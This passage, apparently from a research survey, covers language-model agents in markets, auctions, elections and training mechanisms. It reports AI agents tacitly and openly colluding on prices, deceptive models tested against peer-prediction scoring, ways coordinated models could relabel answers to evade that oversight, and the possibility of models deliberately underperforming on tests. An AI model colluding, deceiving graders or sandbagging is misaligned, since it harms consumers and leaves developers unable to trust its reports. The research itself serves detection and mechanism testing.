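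| Share of rounds or decisions | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accept after learning that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Remaining agent accepts beside a newcomer, no reward | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Newcomer accepts, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both accept after losing their memory, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

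Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent kept breaking the rule. If the reward continued, the new agent often learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, in 13 of 15 Gemini runs and in all the DeepSeek runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the new agent was a different model, so collusion did not require two copies of the same model.

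Cahyono also tried a pricing duopoly and a double auction, but new agents in those markets did not start out competitive, so the experiments could not distinguish persistent collusion from the models' ordinary behaviour. It is therefore still unknown whether collusive prices would survive the same changes.

### Competitive prices, and prices that miss for other reasons

Language models do not always keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer. The Nash price there is close to cost. Most conventional learning algorithms reached it, and 25 of 28 pairings ended in the competitive range, though some needed millions of periods.

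The prices that language models set depended on how Bichler and colleagues connected the models to the market. Models that set a price every period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could hold prices well above cost. Models that received a summary and chose probabilities over prices every 25 periods moved their prices towards the competitive level when they played each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

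Prices can also differ from the competitive price without collusion. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade takes place when two offers meet. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. The table shows results from the fifth and last round, and the models' results are averages over ten runs. Spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

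| Traders | Average price | Spread | Trades | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | $2.03 | 3.5% | 6 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the competitive outcome. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers by a cent at a time and missed profitable trades. A price above $2.00 would look like collusion among sellers, and one below it like collusion among buyers, but Struski and colleagues point out that both readings are doubtful when models miss the competitive price even without colluding.

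The number of bidders matters in repeated auctions, much as the number of sellers does. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* describes Dutch auctions in which models decide when to accept payouts posted by a platform. Without communicating, small groups obtained better prices than they would have under competition, but this advantage disappeared as more bidders joined.

Models that can communicate may fix prices openly. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices, though they were instructed only to maximise profit. One seller proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Explicit agreements like this are easier to detect than tacit collusion, but only if someone reads the messages.

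### Which countermeasures work

The simplest countermeasure is an instruction not to collude, and the evidence on it conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, two patient agents dropped their price from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. This price is far below the Nash price and leaves sellers with almost no profit, so a firm would have good reason to omit the instruction.

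Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original duopoly experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Collusion was weaker than with GPT-4 from the start. Under the more collusive prompt, 76 percent of markets ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate collusion. Charging sellers expected damages for high prices worked better, bringing prices close to the Nash level. An extra seller that entered the market and set random prices had the largest effect.

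*Institutional AI* (2026) compared a prohibition in the prompt with penalties in markets where two firms choose how much to produce. It scored each of 90 runs per condition on a scale where higher numbers mean more collusion. The median was 3.5 with no rule, 3.0 with the prohibition and 2.0 when an automated authority could warn, fine and suspend firms. The penalties reduced collusion in all three same-model pairs and all three mixed pairs, while the prohibition alone made GPT-5 Mini slightly more collusive on average. The authority had to intervene often, taking action in 81 of the 90 runs.

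The effect of a penalty also depends on whether the agents understand what it is for. In Cahyono's experiment, an unexplained fine for each improper acceptance had no significant effect on any of the three models. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 19 percent of rounds, but DeepSeek's only to 82 percent and Gemini's to 86 percent. Repairing the message channel so that complete logs could get through worked immediately, and agents that had been colluding then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

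A market's designer often decides what participants see. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, hiding one seller's past prices from the other cut the price rise from 22 to 7 percent. With GPT-5-mini, prices were still 42 percent above the Nash level after the same change.

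## Mechanisms for training and evaluating language models

In some mechanisms, the language models are the participants and their answers are the reports. To train a model, a developer needs a score for each answer, usually from a judge, who may be a person or another model. As models improve, developers ask them questions that the judge cannot answer. A judge who cannot follow a long proof can only reward answers that look right, and training on those rewards can teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. The developer therefore needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when nobody can check the answers.

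Peer prediction is a family of mechanisms for this problem that score each report by comparing it with somebody else's. Researchers first designed them for people's reviews, survey responses and peer grades. The two kitchen inspectors' bonus for matching reports is a crude version, which they can cheat by calling every kitchen clean. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a more careful version to language models, adapted from a mechanism in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023).

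### Source, target and expert

Two participants answer the same question separately. An expert, which can be a much weaker model, predicts what one of them (the target) answered. The expert then reads the answer of the other participant (the source) and predicts the target's answer again. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the expert first gave the target's actual answer a probability of 0.5 and raised it to 0.8 after reading the source's answer, the source scores log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the probability fell to 0.2 instead, the source scores about −0.92. Each participant acts as the source for every other participant, and its final score is the average. The target earns nothing in its round, but participants do not know which role they are playing when they answer.

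The method relies on the idea that a well-informed answer helps to predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes. The expert therefore doesn't have to judge which answer is right. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the expert's prompt shows three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The program then reads off the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of the target's answer. This works for long answers with full reasoning, which a majority vote could not handle.

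### Two theorems

The first theorem assumes that each participant has a private answer, and that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of private answers is. The developer does not need to know this prior. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and it gives each participant at least as high an expected score as any other equilibrium.

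The proof shows that an honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other on average. Changing the source's answer by some rule, whether by lying or by leaving things out, cannot add information about the target.

This comparison of equilibria holds for the participants but not for the experts, who earn the sum of the two log probabilities, so they earn the most when answers are easy to predict. Schoenebeck and Yu's original mechanism corrects for this by subtracting three times the second term from the source's payment, which makes the combined payment to everyone highest when everyone is honest. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three to make the scores more stable.

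Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem lets priors differ, provided that those of the participants and experts are independent draws from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by abandoning honesty alone, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

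Here I₀ limits how strongly any two participants' answers can be related, L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about the chance of an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts for a question with four options, and roughly 1.6 million of each if answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters. Smaller numbers may also be enough, but the main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem does not guarantee their results.

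### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and hid the correct answers from the scoring program. For the training experiment, they first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

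Another experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones, using copies of the same model with different prompts. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction improved as the gap between participants and expert widened, and still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

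Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert depends on the source. An expert that can solve the problem alone learns little from the source's answer, but a weaker expert has to rely on it, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one harms it more.

The experiments covered models from 0.135 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the 405-billion-parameter model appeared only in a test of whether larger models score higher, which they generally did. The largest models in the main deception tests had 27 billion parameters.

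Other results in the same paper are weaker. The table shows the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

| Size of expert or judge (billion parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
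| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A developer who has a judge about as capable as the participants would do better to use it directly. Qiu and colleagues reply that this kind of correlation is always low when answers are marked only right or wrong, and that it rises to 0.50 when they compare average scores with average accuracy by subject. But the correlation ranges from about 0.8 in biology and mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore works well in mathematics, where developers can often check answers in other ways, and poorly in some subjects where they may need it more.

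The benefit of a wide gap also varies. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44 to 81 percent of questions. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with much smaller participants and the worst from a 3-billion-parameter expert with larger ones, the reverse of the general pattern.

### Whether the deceivers were trying to win

The first theorem concerns participants that try to raise their scores, either because training rewards them for it or because they reason about the score as they answer. The deceptive participants in these tests do not seem to have tried to raise their scores in either way. Their prompt asked for "false yet extremely convincing" answers, and Qiu and colleagues give no indication that it mentioned the score. The participants were trying to deceive a reader, and their low scores were a side effect.

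To address the objection that prompted lies are artificial, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead human evaluators through ordinary training on human feedback. They saw the same pattern. MisleadLM's deception is more realistic, but the model had learned to win people's approval rather than a high peer prediction score.

The training experiment comes closer to testing a model that looks for whatever scores well, because it pushed a model towards higher scores. However, the model learned from answers that the program had already scored, so it could not try new answers, see which ones fooled the expert, and produce more of them. Also, three of the four models that wrote the answers were honest. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that lies told for other reasons score badly, but little evidence about such a model. To test this, a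 developer could train on new answers over many rounds and check accuracy against hidden correct answers throughout.

### When a shared lie pays as well as the truth

A mechanism with an equilibrium in which everyone is honest may also have equilibria in which nobody is. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) call equilibria that reveal nothing a long-standing concern in peer prediction. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that such equilibria can pay at least as well as honesty in the original 2005 method. Schoenebeck and Yu cite an online experiment in which participants found one by settling on whichever report paid best.

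Qiu and colleagues use a score that handles the simplest version of this problem. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each privately believes "yes" half the time, and their beliefs agree 80 percent of the time. The table gives the source's average score.

| Source | Target | What the expert assumes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | both are honest | 0.19 |
| swaps "yes" and "no" | honest | both are honest | −0.64 |
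| always says "yes" | always says "yes" | both always say "yes" | 0 |
| always says "yes" | always says "yes" | both are honest | 0.47 |
| swaps "yes" and "no" | swaps "yes" and "no" | both are honest | 0.19 |

A model that lies alone does badly. Two models that always answer "yes" earn nothing if the expert has detected the pattern, because it can already predict the target without the source. If the expert has not detected it, they earn more than twice as much as honest models. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that experts predict correctly, but in practice the expert has only three earlier questions from which to detect the pattern.

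The last row is the relabelling problem. If a group of models agree to say that every drug they believe safe is unsafe, and the reverse, their answers predict one another exactly as well as before. Relabelling pays as well as honesty when it meets two conditions:

1. It is one-to-one, so that each private answer becomes a different report and no information is lost.
2. The expert's predictions fit the relabelled answers. In this example they do so automatically, because swapping both answers leaves the rate of agreement unchanged. In less symmetrical cases, the expert has to learn the code.

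Changing the formula will not solve this problem. Schoenebeck and Yu cite a proof that no mechanism can reward honesty strictly more than relabelling without some information about the participants' prior. They regard relabelling as unnatural and note that it takes as much effort as honesty. This is reassuring if participants lie to save effort, but less so if a model has some other reason to deceive. The models would also have to settle on the same relabelling, but copies of one model might do this without communicating, much as identical pricing agents opened at the same price.

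Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only one participant deviating alone, and describe collusion as an open problem. This limit mattered in their tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, where a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants but two or three deceivers scored better. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert was more reliable, in that a participant that switched from honesty to deception on its own generally lowered its score, even when most of the others were deceptive.

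They also tested whether the method simply rewards whatever most participants say, using three honest and three deceptive models from different families. Smaller experts were again better at telling the two groups apart. Similarity to the majority is therefore unlikely to explain all the results, although it may explain the failures with the larger expert.

Qiu and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to choose an expert. Such a set would also expose models that relabel everything, but not those that relabel only the questions whose answers the developer does not know.

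Related training methods carry the same risk of shared errors. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards several checking models for agreeing with one another and trains an answering model towards their majority view, so the answering model could learn a falsehood that most of the checkers believe. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, and used the last answer as a reference because the model that gave it had seen the others. Training changed a model less if its answer already helped to predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks, but the models were not choosing answers to raise a score, so the experiment does not test whether the method resists strategic behaviour.

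### Shuffling the answers that people compare

Much training uses rankings instead of written answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and a program uses these comparisons to estimate how much people value any response. The developer then trains the model to produce responses with a high estimated value. Raters might answer carelessly if nobody can check their judgement.

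In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a rater a point for each pair of responses that she and another rater put in the same order, and subtract a point for each pair they order differently. If the two raters rank three responses and disagree about one of the three pairs, she scores 2 − 1 = 1.

Honesty is an equilibrium if the responses look alike in advance and each rater is more likely to see two responses in their true order than in the reverse order. Honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does, so it also suits a cautious rater, or one who only needs a minimum score to be hired again.

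Raters could still all submit the same fixed ranking, such as first, second, third, and score as well as honest ones. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues shuffle and rephrase the responses separately for each rater, so that "first" no longer refers to the same response for everyone. The honest equilibrium then scores higher than any other except one in which every rater reverses their true ranking, which scores the same. Shuffling works only if raters can't use some other feature of the responses to coordinate. For example, models acting as raters might all rank the longest response first, which shuffling wouldn't prevent.

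### Raters who want to influence the model

Chen and colleagues assume that raters care only about their pay. Other raters may care how the finished language model behaves, and misreport to influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategy-proof.

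In one of their examples, the developer chooses between two styles of response, a and b. Suppose style a offers 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of warmth, while style b offers 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. The method estimates each rater's values from their comparisons and picks the style with the higher total value to the two raters.

| First rater's reported values | Total for a | Total for b | Style chosen | First rater's true benefit |
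|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest: detail 1, warmth 0 | 1 | 0.75 | a | 0.5 |
| false: detail 1, warmth −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | b | 0.75 |

The first rater gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike warmth, and the second loses everything as a result. This resembles burying in a Borda count election, where a voter ranks a rival lower than they sincerely would. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count. The lie takes almost no computation, but the rater has to know roughly what the others want.

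In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Strategy-proof methods can also serve the group poorly, since with k raters they achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof turns the problem into an election and applies a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one rater or always choose between the same two options. Either can produce a poor result for the other raters.

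Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem to cases where the developer can adjust each quality, such as detail or warmth, independently of the rest. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, then takes the median across raters for each quality. As with the median voter, someone whose value is below the median gains nothing by exaggerating downwards. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data.

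The mechanism needs no payments, but it is only approximately strategy-proof. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves that maximum. The comparisons must also cover the full range of models the developer might produce, including bad ones, because a lie could lead to any of them. The two-style example violates the independence assumption because the developer cannot add warmth without losing detail.

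If payments are practical, a developer could use VCG instead. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) applies it to households willing to shift their electricity use. Few people can put a price on running the heating two hours later, but most can say which of two schedules they prefer. The method therefore asks each household for K comparisons, estimates its costs from them, and uses the estimates to calculate a VCG allocation and payments. With high probability, a household's gain from lying is bounded by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

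Landolt and colleagues tested this in a simulated electricity market, not in training a language model. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several attempts to apply VCG-style payments to RLHF, but think payments are often impractical there.

### Which participants have to be rational

None of these guarantees relies on participants being too limited to find a profitable lie. They differ in what else they assume.

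| Scheme | Dishonest participants | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction (Qiu and colleagues) | may use any rule for changing their answers, but act alone | maximise their expected score, while experts calculate probabilities correctly |
| Pairwise agreement (Chen and colleagues) | may submit any ranking | are rational and prefer higher scores, whatever their attitude to risk |
| Median of estimated values (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | may report as if they had any values | make comparisons with random errors |
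| VCG from comparisons (Landolt and colleagues) | may give any answers | make comparisons with random errors |

The last two schemes account for people's limitations by treating honest comparisons as noisy. A rater is more likely to choose the option she prefers, especially if she prefers it strongly, but sometimes chooses the other. Landolt and colleagues call this bounded rationality and assume that the planner knows how noisy each household's comparisons are. But a household that lies may use any strategy, so giving it more computing power would not weaken the guarantee.

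The usual results in peer prediction assume Bayesian participants, who update their beliefs correctly on all the information they receive. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, by Feng, Yu and Chen, instead studies participants that learn how to report, which is closer to how developers train language models.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems require experts that calculate probabilities correctly, but their best results came from experts far too weak to do so. The theorems do not predict that a weaker expert should work better, so only the experiments support that finding. The deceivers in those experiments do not appear to have been trying to score well, and a developer who relies on the results is assuming that future models will not try to either, or will be bad at it.

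## Testing a mechanism against model participants

A designer who expects models to miss profitable misreports, or to decline them, can test that expectation before opening a mechanism to them. The test has five steps:

1. Fix every rule, including how the mechanism breaks ties.
2. Generate cases, each with a true type for the model and a report from everyone else.
3. Run an oracle on each case to find the best result that any report could achieve.
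4. Show the model the case and collect its report.
5. Run the mechanism on that report, and compare the outcome with the honest one and with the oracle's.

Nobody has to judge the model's explanation, because the score depends only on the outcome.

### Six hundred small elections

The voting benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues follows this procedure. In each election, the model is one of five voters and sees the other four ballots. The rules are plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Copeland and approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each rule has 40 elections with three candidates, 40 with four and 40 with five, for a total of 600 across all rules. A program draws random rankings and runs the oracle on them until each set of 40 has 20 elections in which the model can gain by misreporting and 20 in which it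 cannot.

Suppose the rule is plurality and the model's true ranking is a, b, c, d. Of the other four voters, two put d first, one puts b first and one puts c first. Ties go to the candidate who comes earliest in the alphabet. The oracle tallies the votes for each of the 24 rankings the model could submit. Only first places matter under plurality, so there are only four distinct tallies.

| Candidate the model ranks first | Votes for a, b, c, d | Winner | Places gained over honesty |
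|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1, 1, 2 | d | 0 |
| b | 0, 2, 1, 2 | b | 2 |
| c | 0, 1, 2, 2 | c | 1 |
| d | 0, 1, 1, 3 | d | 0 |

An honest ballot elects d, the model's last choice. The ballot b, a, c, d is an optimal manipulation, because it elects b and no ballot can elect a. The ballot c, a, b, d is profitable but not optimal. The ballot d, a, b, c is a near miss, which is the benchmark's term for a misreport that gains nothing when another misreport would have been profitable.

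The benchmark has four main measures. The last column shows how a voter who picked a valid ballot at random would score.

| Measure | Elections included | Ballots counted | Random voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | manipulable | those that elect a better candidate than honesty would | 22% |
| Optimal manipulation | manipulable | those that elect the best candidate any ballot could | 21% |
| Near miss | manipulable | misreports that do no better than honesty | 71% |
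| False manipulation | not manipulable | all misreports | 93% |

The random voter's 93 percent is the chance that a random ballot differs from the honest one. Its 22 percent discovery rate also overstates its performance. In manipulable elections, random ballots improve the winner by only 0.05 places on average, compared with 1.26 for the oracle, because the losses from ballots that backfire nearly offset the gains from those that work.

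The random voter's discovery rate also depends on the rule, from 13 percent under Borda to 30 percent under instant runoff. A model that scored 30 percent under both would match chance under instant runoff but more than double it under Borda. Each rule has only 60 manipulable elections, so if a model with one prompt found half of the manipulations, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

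Near misses and false manipulations include some harmless ballots. The ballot a, c, b, d in the example counts as a near miss, even though it has the same effect as the honest ballot under plurality. For approval voting, the benchmark defines honesty as approving the top half of the candidates, rounded up. A voter who approves only her favourite of three candidates thus counts as misreporting, although her ballot is consistent with her true ranking. A designer who wants to measure attempted manipulation should count such ballots separately.

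The elections in which a voter cannot gain by misreporting show whether a model responds to incentives or just misreports out of habit. In the auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran, GPT-4o bid below its value whether or not the payment rule rewarded this. A test that used only first-price auctions, which do reward it, would have made the model look strategic.

As of October 2026, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had published the benchmark's design and these baselines, but no results for language models.

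### Hints and scoring errors

In a related test, the same group had eight models advise a decision-maker whose interests differed slightly from theirs (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026, *Truthful AI Advisors*). The model sees a number between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants to choose that number, while the model wants a choice higher by a fixed gap, such as 0.12. In the most informative equilibrium with that gap, the model's message reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

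Without a hint, the models mostly reported the true number plus the gap, whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. With a gap of 0.12, for example, they reported 0.62 when the true number was 0.50, and a decision-maker who knew this habit could subtract the 0.12. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the gap. The other four models almost never did. The hint therefore revealed a difference in ability that changing the framing had not, although the reasoning models may have recalled a textbook formula.

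These models may not have been passing up a profitable strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who had learned what each kind of message usually meant. Against this decision-maker, models did worse with the hint in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and gap. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only if the others also play the equilibrium. The voting oracle avoids this problem by finding the best response to the actual ballots.

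A scoring error also reversed the study's main finding at first. The scoring program used the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. With the smallest gap, it rated GPT-5.5's messages as revealing very little, although 80 percent of them stated the equilibrium intervals exactly. The researchers confirmed the correction by checking the message text directly. A designer can do the same on a sample before trusting any automatic score.

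### When the oracle cannot try everything

If an auction sells ten items and allows 1,000 different bids on each, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports. A tester cannot try them all, but can search for profitable lies and record the largest gain found. This is an estimate of regret, the most a participant could gain by lying:

regret_i = max_lie u_i(f(lie, others)) − u_i(f(truth, others))

In a strategy-proof mechanism, regret is always zero. A search that misses the best lie underestimates regret, so a small estimate may only mean that the search was poor. A large estimate proves that participants can manipulate the mechanism.

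*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines auctions that other researchers designed by training neural networks to earn high revenue with low regret. The usual search for a profitable lie starts from random bids and adjusts them step by step to raise the bidder's profit. It can get stuck on a lie that no small change improves. The paper's method first finds the best lie about each item separately, which takes only 10,000 checks per bidder, then starts the search from those lies and their combination. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

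| Auction design | Regret, original search | Regret, improved search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer had seemed to earn the most revenue while remaining almost truthful, but the original search for profitable misreports had started from only one random set of bids, compared with 1,000 for RegretNet. The improved search found no further profitable misreports for RegretNet.

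Testing lies about a single item also takes little compute and provides a check on the broader search. In ALGnet, these lies alone gain 0.0022, more than the original search found with lies about all ten items, so that search had clearly failed.

### Searching for manipulations in course allocation

*Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of search to a mechanism that business schools use to assign courses. Students rate courses and receive nearly equal budgets of artificial money. A program then looks for prices at which every student can have the best schedule she can afford without overfilling any course. In theory, the gain from lying vanishes as the number of students grows, but the proof requires far more students than any school has.

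The search starts from a student's honest ratings. It raises or lowers the weight of one course at a time, reruns the allocation, and keeps the change that helps her most. It stops when no single change helps. Each trial used only five random draws, so Budish and colleagues reran promising manipulations up to 200 times and kept those with statistically significant gains.

Budish and colleagues' new version of the program also adjusts students' budgets slightly so that the courses fill exactly. The adjustments depend on the ratings, which may give students a reason to lie. They therefore added an envy rule, under which no student may prefer the schedule of someone with a lower lottery rank. The table shows how many manipulations the search found and the average gain in the student's utility when she knew her classmates' preferences but not the lottery.

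| School | No envy rule | Original envy rule | Revised envy rule | Harvard Business School's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business school, 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Ivy League business school, 500 students | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Another business school, 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |

Harvard Business School's mechanism was already known to be manipulable. The search found manipulations in it, which makes the failure to find any elsewhere more informative.

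One manipulation the search found at the Ivy League school exploited the original envy rule. Suppose Alice wants both the last seat in a popular computing course and some independent research units, which never run out. She likes the research units more. If she says so, she doesn't envy Bob when he gets the computing seat, so the program can set her budget below his. If she instead rates the computing course higher, she would envy him, so the program can't set her budget below his when she has the better lottery rank. She gets the research units either way, so the lie never hurts her.

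Budish and colleagues had worked on the algorithm for more than a year without predicting this lie. After the search found it, they revised the envy rule to compare Alice's schedule with Bob's courses plus any courses free to everyone. Under the revised rule, Alice would envy Bob even if she reported honestly, so she has nothing to gain by lying about the research units.

Real students might combine changes that the search did not test, but they would also have less information than the search used. The search also treats the ratings that students submitted as their true preferences, although some may have been strategic. Budish and Othman, two of the researchers, are founding directors of the company that sells the mechanism.

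### Training an attacker

In a mechanism with many rounds, a manipulator needs a whole strategy instead of a single false report. A tester can train a program to find one by rewarding it for profit against fixed opponents. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, combined such training with search. In small games, where they could compute the best response exactly, their method came close to it. In large games, it learned to beat strong players, including a version of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

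Testing with a weak attacker underestimates the danger, just as a weak search does. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore trains three attackers by different methods and uses the most successful one's result, but only as a lower bound on the danger.

For auctions, some methods also estimate how much a search may have missed. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) searches for an equilibrium, then separately calculates how much a bidder could still gain by deviating from it. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) estimates this gain from sample auctions and bounds the error, but the bound loosens exponentially as auctions for bundles of items become more complex.

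### How a test can understate the threat

Models in the voting benchmark cannot run code, although a short program could try every ballot. Their answers are limited to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and they are told to output only their ballot. A model without a separate space for reasoning therefore has to choose among as many as 120 rankings without writing out any counts. Tools can make a large difference. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), language models played the deduction game Clue almost perfectly once they could use a table that tracked which cards each rival might hold.

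Results for older models can also give false reassurance. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models write strategies as programs for situations where individual and group interests conflict. When the agents put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones.

The prompt also matters. Of the benchmark's four prompts, one tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, another says that honest voting is important, a third tells it to get the best winner it can, and the fourth gives that same instruction to "a computational social choice expert". A designer who wants to know what users could achieve should look at the highest discovery rate under any prompt, because users can write their own. Measuring what a model does by default would require a fifth prompt that gives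 only the facts of the election.

A test that hides the other ballots is realistic only if real manipulators can't see them either. Holliday and colleagues found that instant runoff resists manipulation by small neural networks with partial information, but not by a fully informed manipulator. A voting rule could therefore pass the test and still be manipulated if the ballots leak.

Testing one model at a time also misses manipulations that several models could carry out together. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an extension in which the oracle tries every combination of ballots for a group. With five candidates, two voters have 14,400 possible combinations and three have about 1.7 million, which is still few enough for a computer to check.

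Finally, a model may work out a profitable ballot but still vote honestly, perhaps because it recognises the test or because its training discourages manipulation. It would then score the same as a model that couldn't find the ballot. To check for this, a tester can ask the model separately which ballot would get this voter the best winner. If a model that votes honestly answers correctly, it has the ability to manipulate, but a wrong answer proves little because the model could be deliberately underperforming on that question too.

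### How a test can overstate the threat

The benchmark's elections are far easier to manipulate than most real ones. Each has only five voters, so a single ballot often decides the result, and the benchmark was designed so that half of its elections are manipulable. In a large electorate, one vote rarely matters. Suppose one election in 1,000 offers a profitable manipulation. A model that finds 80 percent of these manipulations and misreports in 10 percent of the other elections would average about 100 pointless misreports and 0.8 profitable ones per 1,000 elections.

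Results from models can also be misleading when the real participants will be people. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest using model bidders only to rank possible auction formats before testing the best ones on people.

The benchmark also gives the model every other ballot, which real voters almost never see. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest replacing the known ballots with a range of possible ones and scoring each report by its average result. The course-allocation study gives an idea of how much this could matter. At the Ivy League school without an envy rule, Budish and colleagues repeated the search with classmates drawn at random from the real student body, so the student knew only what preferences were typical. The average gain fell from 13.5 to 7.4 percent, but the number of successful manipulations fell only from 21 to 20.

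## Revising the threat model

A participant who could manipulate a mechanism still has to decide whether the attempt is worth making. Roughly, it is if

pG − (1 − p)L > c

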